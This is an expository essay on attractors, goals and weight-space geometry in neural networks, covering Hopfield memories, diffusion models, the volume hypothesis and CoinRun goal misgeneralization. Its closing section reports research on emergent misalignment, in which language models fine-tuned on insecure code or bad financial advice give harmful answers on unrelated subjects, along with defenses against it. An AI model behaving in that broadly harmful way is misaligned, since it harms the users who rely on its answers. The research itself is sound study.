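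In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that most solutions found by separate runs of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, can have their units reordered so that no barrier lies between any two solutions. They describe such solutions as sharing a basin, meaning a region of low loss with no barriers inside it, which may contain many resting points instead of a single attractor.

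They trained more than 3,000 networks but couldn't try every reordering. Instead, they showed that the barriers between separately trained networks resembled those between randomly reordered copies of one network. The conjecture predicts this resemblance, but the evidence is indirect because other differences between networks could produce similar barriers.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested the idea more directly with algorithms that match the units of one network to those of another. They removed the barrier for networks that read handwritten digits and for wide networks that classify small photographs. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs, the barrier fell by only 67 percent. The method also failed for narrow networks and early in training. They also constructed solutions that no reordering could link, but these didn't come from ordinary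 training, so they don't contradict the conjecture.

A failed match doesn't refute the conjecture either. The units in a network with three layers of 512 units can be ordered in about 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways, and Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. Averaging itself can also cause problems. *REPAIR* (2022) reports that in averaged networks, deeper units respond less and less to changes in the input.

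Linking pairs of networks also isn't enough to show that there is a single basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence supported finding a suitable reordering for each pair of networks, but didn't show that a single reordering could link a network to all the others at once. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu found that the barrier remaining after reordering doesn't simply fall as a two-layer network gets wider.

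### Wider symmetries in transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have further symmetries. For example, we can rotate the internal coordinates that all the layers share without changing what the network computes, as long as we adjust every layer's weights to match. These rotations can be arbitrarily small, so the orbits are infinite, like the ring of directions in which a round column can buckle.

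In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used these symmetries to link small transformers. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach to much larger ones by adjusting both networks instead of only one.

| Pair of networks | Barrier without matching | With reordering only | With wider symmetries |
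|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Small language models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| Pythia language models, 160 million weights (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | – | 0.18 |
| Pythia language models, 1 billion weights (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | – | 0.23 |
| Large image transformers (Li and Shen) | 6.47 | – | 0.66 |

For a language model, a barrier of 4.60 means that the worst mixture typically gives the correct next piece of text about a hundredth of the probability that the original models give it. With a barrier of 0.23, it gives about four-fifths. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, which is similar in size. Li and Shen suggest that the barrier depends on training data, starting weights and training details as well as size.

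These methods choose their transformations after training to lower the barrier. This is less suspect than the contrived symmetry of the tilted system, because the network's design fixes which transformations are available and each one leaves the original network's function unchanged. But a low barrier between two networks means only that they and their mixtures do well on the data used to measure the loss. The two networks may still compute different functions. Bürgin and colleagues describe transformations that barely change a network's behavior on the inputs it receives but change it substantially on others.

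Two settings of a model's weights can have no loss barrier between them and still compute different functions. Suppose the model f(x) = cx + dx³, with weights c and d, is trained to return −1, 0 and 1 for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The settings c = 1, d = 0 and c = 0, d = 1 both fit perfectly, as does every weighted average of them, so the loss barrier between them is zero. But for the input 2, the first setting returns 2, the second returns 8, and the setting halfway between them returns 5.

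## Intended and unintended attractors in associative memories

The design-or-selection criterion is another way to pick out the goal of a system with several attractors. It defines the goal as the attractor that the system's designers built it to reach, or that natural selection favored it for reaching. Artificial memories are a good test of this criterion because the designer lists the intended attractors before building the network, and the finished network usually has others as well.

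### How a Hopfield network recalls

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that recovers a whole memory from part of it. Hopfield's example is a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should complete the reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally even from the misspelled "Vannier". Memories that work this way are called associative. Hopfield made each stored item an attractor, so that a partial or damaged copy of the item is a starting state in that attractor's basin.

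Hopfield's units had the values 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is simpler with −1 and +1. Each pair of units i and j has a connection with a weight, wᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions. To store a set of patterns, we set

wᵢⱼ = sum over the patterns of (value of unit i) × (value of unit j)

The weight between two units increases by 1 for each pattern in which they agree and decreases by 1 for each pattern in which they disagree. No unit connects to itself.

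To recall a pattern, the units update one at a time in random order. If sⱼ is the current value of unit j, the input to unit i is

hᵢ = sum over the other units of wᵢⱼsⱼ

The unit becomes +1 if its input is positive and −1 if it is negative.

This process must stop. Define the energy E of a state as minus the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of units. The terms that involve unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. An update flips unit i only if sᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, and after the flip they have the same sign, so these terms change from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ|. Each flip therefore lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|, and because there are only finitely many states, the energy can't keep falling forever.

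The argument holds only if the weights between each pair of units are the same in both directions. When Hopfield gave 30 units random weights without this symmetry, most runs still reached a stable state, but some ended in a cycle or wandered near one state.

### Three patterns and fourteen stable states

Suppose we store three patterns in a network of eight units.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
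|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Majority vote | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| Input in the majority state | 9 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −9 |

Units 1 and 2 agree in A and B and disagree in C, so the weight between them is +1. Units 1 and 8 disagree in all three patterns, so the weight between them is −3. When the network is in state A, every unit's input has size 5 and the same sign as the unit, so no unit changes. A is stable, with an energy of −20, and so are B and C. The negatives of all three are also stable because of the sign symmetry.

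The majority vote gives each unit the value it has in at least two of the three patterns. Nobody stored this state, but the last row of the table shows that every unit's input has the right sign, so the state is also stable. It matches each stored pattern in six places out of eight, and its energy is −12. An attractor like this, which the designer didn't intend, is called spurious.

Fourteen of the network's 256 states are stable. Six are the stored patterns A, B and C and their negatives. The other eight are majority votes of the three patterns, and there are eight because any of the patterns can be replaced with its negative before the vote. From a random starting state, the network ends in one of these eight about 51 percent of the time.

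The network can fail to recover A even when only one unit is wrong. In the state +++−−−−−, only unit 4 differs from A. Unit 4 has an input of 5, so updating it restores A. But unit 5 has an input of 1, so if it updates first, the network moves to the majority vote and stays there. Each outcome occurs half the time.

Larger networks with fewer patterns per unit reach their stored patterns more often. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85 percent of runs ended in a stored pattern, 10 percent in stable states "of no obvious meaning", and 5 percent very near a stored pattern. The network reached some patterns 20 times as often as others, so their basin stability differed greatly.

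### Capacity, mixtures and noise

Random patterns interfere with one another, whereas the three above do not, because any two of them match in exactly half their places. Suppose we store 10 random patterns in 100 units and put the network in one of them. That pattern contributes 99 to the input that holds each unit in place. The other nine together add or subtract a random amount, typically about 30, so an error in any given unit is unlikely. As we store more patterns, errors become more common, and each error disturbs the inputs to other units.

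Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how many patterns a very large network can store. Up to about 0.138 patterns per unit, every stored pattern has an attractor close to it, which differs from the pattern in at most about 1.5 percent of its units. A network with 1,000 units can therefore hold about 138 patterns. Beyond that limit, these attractors suddenly disappear.

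They also described two kinds of unintended state. One kind is a mixture, which resembles several stored patterns at once, as the majority vote does. A symmetric mixture can be stable if it combines an odd number of patterns, but not if it combines an even number, because the vote is then tied at many units. Mixtures of three appear when there are fewer than about 0.03 patterns per unit. A network with 20 patterns in 1,000 units has 9,120 possible mixtures of three (1,140 ways to choose the patterns, times eight combinations of signs), compared with 40 stored patterns and negatives.

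Spin-glass states, named after a kind of disordered magnet, are unintended attractors that don't substantially resemble any stored pattern. Amit and colleagues found that these states have lower energy than the stored patterns when the network holds between 0.051 and 0.138 patterns per unit. In that range, the network can still recall a pattern if it starts close enough to it. So we can't identify the intended attractors by looking for the lowest energy.

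Random noise can remove mixtures while leaving the stored patterns in place. Physicists measure this noise by a temperature T. At temperature T, a unit sometimes takes the opposite of the value its input favors, and does so more often when the input is weak. On the scale that Amit and colleagues use, the stored patterns become unstable at T = 1. Their companion paper, *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985), shows that mixtures are stable only below T = 0.46, provided the network is very large and holds a fixed number of patterns. At T = 0.5, a stored pattern persists with about 2 percent of its units wrong at any moment, but no mixture is stable.

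The eight-unit network shows why. Every unit in pattern A has an input of size 5, while six of the eight units in the majority vote have inputs of size 1, which a little noise can overcome.

### Unlearning

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, proposed a way to weaken spurious states. They started the network from a random state, let it settle, and applied the storage rule in reverse to the state it reached, with the weight change scaled by a small number ε. They repeated this many times.

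In a network with 32 units and five memories, random starts before unlearning led to the most accessible memory three times as often as to the least accessible. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4, and far fewer starts led to spurious states. As an example of a common type of spurious state, a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" can also recall "Walter, grey", because grey resembles black and white equally.

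The procedure does not check whether the state it unlearns was a stored one. In the eight-unit network, one step of unlearning with ε = 0.2 reduces the support for each unit in the unlearned state by 1.4. If that state is the majority vote, six of its units had support of only 1, so the state becomes unstable. If it is pattern A, the support falls from 5 to 3.6 and A remains stable. Unlearning therefore removes the least stable states first, which in this case are the spurious ones. Hopfield and colleagues warn that too much unlearning also destroys the memories.

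*Dreaming neural networks* (2018) gives a further reason why unlearning works. Spurious states exponentially outnumber stored ones, so a heavily loaded network that starts in a random state is likely to settle in a spurious one. *Eigenvector Dreaming* (2023) reports that, with the right number of unlearning steps, a network can recall its patterns without errors up to a load of about 0.59 patterns per unit, more than four times the original capacity. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (2026) examines how reliable the method is, which researchers are still working out.

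### Telling stored states from spurious ones

Another approach is to leave the spurious states in the network and recognize them. In *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors*, Robins and McCallum (2004) used a state's energy profile, which lists how strongly the network supports each unit's present value, from weakest to strongest. The profile is eight 5s for pattern A, and six 1s followed by two 9s for the majority vote. Dividing the weakest support by the strongest gives 1 for A and 1/9 for the majority vote. Robins and McCallum's "stability ratio" similarly compares the least stable tenth of the units with the most stable tenth.

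In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) note that the best cutoff for this ratio varied between networks. They instead trained simple classifiers on whole energy profiles. Their networks had 256 units and stored noisy copies of 20 underlying patterns, which the paper calls prototypes. The classifiers had to distinguish the stored copies, the prototypes and other spurious states.

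One typical classifier correctly classified 99.2 percent of the spurious states and 95.6 percent of the prototypes. But prototypes were so rare that only about 3 percent of the states it labeled as prototypes were correct. Most of its mistakes were noisy copies, which are all unstable in these networks, so checking for stability first would remove them. Only 44 percent of the remaining states labeled as prototypes would then be correct.

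To train these classifiers, the researchers needed a record of which patterns they had stored. The profile is indirect evidence of how a state arose, and it varies between networks. A designer can also build a label into the patterns. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) describes a method by Gascuel and colleagues that adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the rest of the pattern, to each stored item. If a spurious state's code is effectively random, a 10-unit code will be correct about once in 1,000 times. But the network processes the code like any other part of the pattern, and only someone who knows the formula can use it as a label.

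### When the unintended state is the useful one

Suppose the designer of the eight-unit network wanted to recover a single original pattern, and A, B and C were damaged copies of it, each with two units wrong. The majority vote would then be the correct answer. The weights, the basins and the 14 stable states would be the same as before, but the majority-vote state would now be the goal instead of a spurious state.

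McAlister and colleagues studied this use in larger networks. If a network stores n copies of a pattern and each unit of a copy is wrong with probability p, the strength of the original, or prototype, is proportional to

n(1 − 2p)²

For the three patterns here, n is 3 and p is 1/4, so the strength is 0.75, compared with 1 for a single stored pattern. With 100 copies and p = 0.2, it is 36. The networks in the 2025 study stored 100 such copies of each of 20 prototypes, or 2,000 patterns in 256 units. This is nearly 8 patterns per unit, far beyond capacity, and none of the copies was stable. The 20 prototypes were stable, even though they were not among the stored patterns. With only 10 copies of each, the prototypes were usually unstable too.

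A network can store none of the patterns its designer entered and still represent what those patterns have in common. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted the network for.

### Dense memories and blended states

In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield introduced dense associative memories, which hold many more patterns. McAlister and colleagues explain in a 2024 review that these networks replace the square in the original energy with a faster-growing function. A state's overlap with a pattern is the number of matching units minus the number of mismatches. Apart from constants, the original network lowers its energy by raising the sum of the squared overlaps. A dense memory can instead raise the sum of the cubes of the positive overlaps.

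The majority vote has an overlap of 4 with each stored pattern. Flipping unit 4 would change the three overlaps to 6, 2 and 2.

| | Majority vote | After flipping unit 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 48 | 44 | The unit stays as it is |
| Sum of cubes | 192 | 232 | The unit flips |

With cubes, A, B and C are still stable, but the majority vote is not. The negatives of A, B and C are no longer stable either, because negative overlaps no longer count. Changing the energy function has removed these attractors, although the patterns to store are the same.

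With an exponential function, the number of patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the number of units. A later version by Ramsauer and colleagues also allows units to take any value, not just −1 and +1. It works much like attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input.

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, use a closely related energy to show how such networks can blend memories:

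E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β|x − ξ|²)

Here x is the state, the sum runs over the stored points ξ, and β controls how sharply the network distinguishes them. With two stored points, at −1 and +1 on a line, the energy has zero slope where x = tanh(2βx). If β = 2, the energy has two minima, each within 0.001 of a stored point. If β is 1/2 or less, the only minimum is at 0, halfway between the stored points. The network then settles at a point that nobody stored and has no attractor at either stored point.

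### From memorizing to generalizing

Diffusion models, which include many image generators, learn to remove noise from pictures. They create a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Pham and colleagues treat this process as an attempt to recall a memory, in which the training images are the stored patterns and the noise level corresponds to 1/β.

For each of four image collections, they trained models on 38 different amounts of data, ranging from two pictures to the full collection. From each model they generated four times as many pictures as it had trained on, and sorted the generated pictures as follows.

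| Type | Close match among training images? | Close match among generated images? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalized | No | No |

If a model produces nearly the same picture from different random starts, that picture probably has a basin of attraction. If the picture isn't in the training data, the attractor is spurious. One such picture showed a shirt with a single sleeve, although the shirts in the training data had either two sleeves or none.

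As the amount of training data increased, the models went from mostly reproducing their training images to mostly producing new pictures that never repeated, with spurious pictures most common in between. This test could miss spurious attractors if a model had so many that it rarely reached the same one twice, but generating up to eight times as many pictures as there were training images didn't change the overall result.

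A simpler experiment by Pham and colleagues shows what may be happening. They trained models on points from a circle. With two training points, the model had an attractor at each. With nine, it began to form attractors where there was no training point. With 1,000, the low-energy states formed a continuous ring. In the ideal limit, the energy depends only on the distance from the center, so the points of the circle form an attractor only as a group, like the resting arrangements of the billiard table.

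Pham and colleagues also estimated basin sizes by measuring how much noise they could add to a picture before the model failed to recover it. Memorized pictures had the largest basins, spurious ones had smaller basins, and generalized pictures had almost none. These estimates treat each basin as a ball, so they would miss any long tentacles like those in the ring of oscillators.

The evidence for large commercial-scale models is weaker. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers examined a few hand-picked pictures and found some whose energy valleys curved less sharply than those of memorized images but more sharply than those of apparently new ones. They don't claim that these spurious pictures are mixtures of training images. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a longer treatment of the same work, calls spurious states the first signs of generalization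 but says the work doesn't prove that they cause it.

Attractors at the training patterns are intended in a Hopfield network but usually unwanted in an image generator, because the people who build it want new pictures and an attractor at a training image can expose private or copyrighted material. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes generalization as a failure to store all the data points as memories. On that description, the builders of an image generator want it to fail at the task that a Hopfield network performs.

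### Which attractors did the designer intend?

By the design-or-selection criterion, A, B and C are the goals of the first eight-unit network because the designer wanted them, and the eight majority votes are errors. The network's dynamics don't contain this distinction. Reversing every sign in A leaves all the weights unchanged, because each weight depends on the product of two units' values. A designer who stores A, B and C therefore builds the same network as one who stores −A, B and C, but A is a goal by the criterion only in the first case.

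A defender can accept this. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in where they came from, and we still consider the difference real. But the defender must then also accept that nobody can determine a network's goals by examining the network, however thoroughly, without information about its history.

A system's design history may not settle which attractors were intended. Nobody entered the negatives of the stored patterns into Hopfield's 30-unit network, yet Hopfield counted them among the assigned memories. A diffusion model has at least three candidates for what it was "designed for": the images its builders supplied, the training objective they chose, and the new pictures they hoped to get. A network that met the objective perfectly would memorize the supplied images, so the intended attractors differ depending on whether we go by the objective or by the builders'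 hopes.

### Malfunction

The best argument for the criterion is that it allows for a system going wrong, and so avoids Bedau's objection about malfunctioning systems. For example, if every attractor is a goal, then ventricular fibrillation is a goal of the heart, because the heart muscle usually keeps quivering without pumping blood until an electric shock stops it.

Selected-effect accounts of function avoid this conclusion by looking to evolutionary history. As Tugby summarizes the idea, the goal of a heart is to beat because natural selection preserved hearts for beating. Fibrillation is then a malfunction, however stable it is. The eight-unit network needs a similar distinction between intended and unintended attractors, because its behavior hardly separates them. If we flip one randomly chosen unit, the network returns to a stored pattern 50 percent of the time and to the majority vote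 about 46 percent of the time.

Defenders of the system-property view reply that a system's history doesn't determine what it is directed toward. According to Tugby, they regard goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property, which even a system that arose by accident could have. Tugby recounts Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 example of a weapon whose organization directs it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. If the weapon turns to follow a fleeing bystander and ignores an enemy soldier, it seems perverse to say that the soldier is its goal.

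System-property theorists also object that explaining goals by a designer's intentions just explains one kind of purpose by another. The objection is fair to the design half of the criterion if the aim is to explain purpose in physical terms, but it doesn't apply to the selection half, because natural selection has no intentions.

A case that Tugby takes from the philosopher Douglas Ehring supports the other side. A bird of prey consistently misses its target slightly, so it wounds its prey without killing it. If we judge by what the bird does and would do, its goal is to wound. Its evolutionary history suggests that its goal is to kill and that it is bad at killing, which is surely the more natural description.

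The weapon and the bird support conflicting notions of goal, and I see no reason to expect one notion to fit both. Someone running from the weapon needs to know where it will steer, which depends on how it now works. Someone repairing the weapon or treating the bird needs a standard of correct operation, which present dynamics don't supply. The criterion gives such a standard whenever the history is clear enough, but it can't predict which attractor a system will reach.

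Even as a standard, a list of intended attractors isn't enough for a memory, because its intended goals are conditional, like those of the toggle switch. If we give the eight-unit network a damaged copy of A and it settles at B, it has made a mistake even though B is an intended attractor. Hopfield tested for this by altering stored patterns in the 30-unit network. When the starting state differed from the nearest memory in five units or fewer, the network reached that memory more than 90 percent of the time. When it differed in 12 units, the rate fell to about 20 percent, twice what chance would give.

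## What training selects when many networks fit the data

The designer of a Hopfield network calculates its weights from a list of patterns, but most neural networks get theirs by training on examples. Many weight settings usually fit the examples equally well, even if we count networks that differ only in the order of their units as one, and they can behave differently on new inputs. One might picture training as a ball rolling into one of many dips, and infer the finished network's goal from the dip where the ball lands.

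This picture mixes up two dynamical systems. During training, the state is the set of weights, and the rule of motion changes them to lower the loss. When someone uses the finished network, the weights are fixed and are part of the rule, and the state is the activity of the units. A weight setting where training comes to rest is an attractor of training, but the network in use doesn't tend toward it because the weights no longer change. Some trained networks have no attractors in use. For example, a typical network that sorts photographs passes each one through its layers once and stops, so it has no continuing activity that could settle.

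### One training objective, eight attractors

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied a network of 1,000 units that feed back into one another, so activity continues after an input ends. The network had three inputs and three outputs. Each input was mostly silent but occasionally sent a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and each output had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two. The network therefore had to store three bits, which have 2³ = 8 combinations.

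To find out how the trained network did this, they looked for its fixed points. If x is the activity of all the units and its rule of motion is x' = F(x), the quantity

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. Minimizing q can therefore locate unstable fixed points, which an ordinary simulation would move away from. Starting from 600 states that occurred while the network was working, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were unstable in a single direction, like the top of a mountain pass between two valleys, and two were unstable in four directions and had no obvious use. When Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened a pulse, the network came closer and closer to one of the passes, and then crossed into the next attractor's basin.

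The training objective covered only the outputs. This network met it using eight attractors, which nobody had designed it to have. As with the toggle switch, neither a single attractor nor "any of the eight" describes what the network is for.

The goal is best stated as a relation between inputs and outputs, in which each output should match the last pulse on its input. The network needs all eight attractors to do this, but the goal can be stated without mentioning them. A move from one attractor to another is a success if a pulse causes it, but an error if random noise does.

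### Why some functions take up more room

A network with many more weights than training examples can fit the examples and still do badly on new ones. In their slides on *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues describe an image classifier with more than 10,000 weights that could get every training image right and 10,000 test images wrong. Ordinary training rarely produces such a network. Many researchers attribute this to a hidden bias in gradient descent toward solutions that generalize, meaning that they also work on new examples. Another explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that solutions that generalize take up much more of weight space than those that don't, so training is more likely to land on one.

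A rough count shows why some functions might fill more of weight space than others. Suppose a network has ten hidden units, each with two input weights and one output weight, and each weight can have one of ten values, including zero. If a function needs a unit, all three of that unit's weights must have the right values, which happens in one case out of 1,000. If the function doesn't need the unit, it is enough for the output weight to be zero, which happens in one case out of ten. Leaving aside the different ways to order the units, each additional unit that a function needs makes it about 100 times rarer. Simple functions, which need fewer units, therefore fill more of weight space, and they often generalize well.

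This count breaks down if weights can vary continuously, because a random weight is then almost never exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, got around the problem by showing that a small network's function can survive slight changes to all the weights of a larger network that contains it. They considered a large network of width W and depth D whose weights someone draws at random from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit n examples. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the large network's probability of error on a new example is, with high probability, at most about

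wdWD/n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the large network's width roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this bound. A weaker version holds even if some of the training labels are false. The theorem is about random drawing, which Madhow and Wang call the "dumbest possible" learning rule and which nobody could carry out on a large network. It doesn't tell us what gradient descent will find.

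"Volume" also has a different meaning here from the one in basin stability. Basin stability measures the set of starting states that lead to an attractor, while the volume hypothesis is about the size of the set of weights that already fit the examples. One function can have the larger volume in the second sense but the smaller in the first. Suppose a network has one weight between 0 and 10. Function A fits the examples if the weight is between 1 and 2, function B fits if it is between 8 and 8.1, and a hump in the loss at 3 separates them. A takes up 91 percent of the fitting range, but gradient descent from a random start reaches A only 30 percent of the time, because every start above 3 leads to B.

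### Comparing training with random guessing

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether the two measures agree in real networks. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopping each copy when it classified every training example correctly. They recorded each copy's yes-or-no answers on a test set and counted each distinct string of answers as a function. The fraction of copies that arrived at a function estimates its basin stability, the share of starting weights that lead to it. They compared this with the probability that random weights would give the same function if they fit the training data. They estimated that probability with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

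The two probabilities agreed well for several types of network and versions of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even though the probabilities under random weights varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues concluded that volume mostly determines what training finds. The optimizer, the learning rate and the number of examples per step had smaller but measurable effects.

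*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported a more direct test. Its "guess-and-check" method draws random weights until it finds a network that gets every training example right. This is practical only for tiny training sets, and the experiments used 2 to 32 images from two classes. The guessed networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with similar losses, calculated after rescaling the weights. According to the slides, SGD would have done much better without this matching.

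In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of the apparent tie between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. Drawing them evenly from −1 to 1 makes the outputs large, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the answers are right, and training nearly stops. They repeated the test with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 percent on new images and guessing averaged 82.8 percent. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3 percent. Guessing was unaffected, because scaling a layer's weights doesn't change this kind of network's answers.

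This result is strong evidence that volume alone does not explain which functions training finds. Changing the starting weights greatly changed the functions that training found, even though it did not change the mix of functions among randomly drawn networks. But the experiment used very little data, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that this affected the result.

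To study larger training sets, they used networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. Their basic network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. A program moved through these settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it visited a combination of training and test accuracy, it added a penalty that made it less likely to return to that combination, until it was visiting all of them about equally often. The total penalties then showed how many settings had each combination. The table gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training examples, and the average test accuracy after gradient descent.

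| Images | Training examples | Random fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data increase. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Gradient descent's lead over random sampling shrank between 30 and 300 examples in every network they tried. Between 300 and 600 examples, it grew slightly in three of six cases when they trained on small batches. At 600 examples, gradient descent still beat random sampling in every case, by 5 to 14 points.

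Whether the volume hypothesis holds can also depend on the network's shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that for matrix factorization, a simplified model of neural networks, the hypothesis fails when the network is wide enough compared with its depth and holds when it is deep enough compared with its width.

### The volume around a trained network

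Randomly guessing the weights of a working language model is infeasible, but we can estimate the volume of weights around a trained model that give similar predictions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start at the trained weights and move in a random straight line until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. They repeat this in many directions and calculate the volume from the distances. Most of the volume comes from a few directions in which the weights can move very far. Random lines almost always miss those directions, so the simple method greatly underestimates the volume. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by using information that the optimizer collected during training to aim more lines in those directions.

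Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million weights. The estimated chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves nearly the same way is one in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. With this many weights, small differences in distance produce enormous differences in volume. If the network's weights could move 1 percent farther in every direction, the volume would be about 10¹³⁴'⁰⁰⁰ times as large.

They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on the training images but badly on a separate set. The poisoned network had the smaller volume by the end of training, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But it had the larger volume for much of training, until about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

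These estimates leave out some of the relevant volume. They include only weights that a straight line can reach without leaving the region of similar behavior, so they would miss tentacles like those in the ring of oscillators. They also describe only one neighborhood at a time. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that many small regions with similar generalization can together have more volume than one large region. Scherlis and Belrose consider their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they doubt its strongest form, in which training draws fitting networks in exact proportion to their volume. They suggest that optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, may reduce the advantage that simple functions get from their volume.

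Networks that are equally good at a task can differ in how well they retain that ability through further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had all learned arithmetic with remainders, some trained with the optimizer AdamW and others drawn by a method that favors large volumes. When the networks then memorized new, noisy data, the AdamW networks fell to about 75 percent accuracy on the original task, while those drawn by volume kept about 95 percent.

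### The coin and the end of the level

Even if we could predict the function that training finds, its goal might be unclear, because the training examples may not distinguish one goal from another. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, has to avoid monsters and lava, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). On these levels, an agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go to the end.

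When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. It was still good at the game but was pursuing something other than what its designers wanted. This is called goal misgeneralization.

Counting coins alone could hide the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent ran past coins it could have collected, and its small lead may have come only from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck.

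A modest change in the training levels was enough to produce the intended behavior. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Going straight to the wall no longer guaranteed a reward during training, so the training data now distinguished the two goals.

### Narrow and general misalignment

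Language models present a similar ambiguity. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they named emergent misalignment. At least two kinds of solution fit a set of examples that contains only bad financial advice. A narrow solution gives bad advice about money and behaves normally otherwise, while a general one gives harmful answers on many subjects.

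Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how the learning rate changed during training to see whether a model could learn bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which the run that fit the advice better also behaved better on other questions. With only 24 test questions, they found differences of up to 19 points on a 100-point scale. With their largest question sets, the differences shrank to about 4 points or less, so most of the apparent advantage was due to chance. Broad misalignment mostly rose as the model fit the advice more closely.

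This agrees with earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite as finding the general solution more efficient, more stable and easier to reach than the narrow one. These changes of schedule didn't lead to a narrow solution, but the search covered only one model, one dataset and one method of fine-tuning, and every run began from the same weights. A search that started from different weights might still find one. Developers would like training to favor the narrow solution. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, judge four modifications of training partly by whether they prevent broad misalignment while still allowing the narrow kind.

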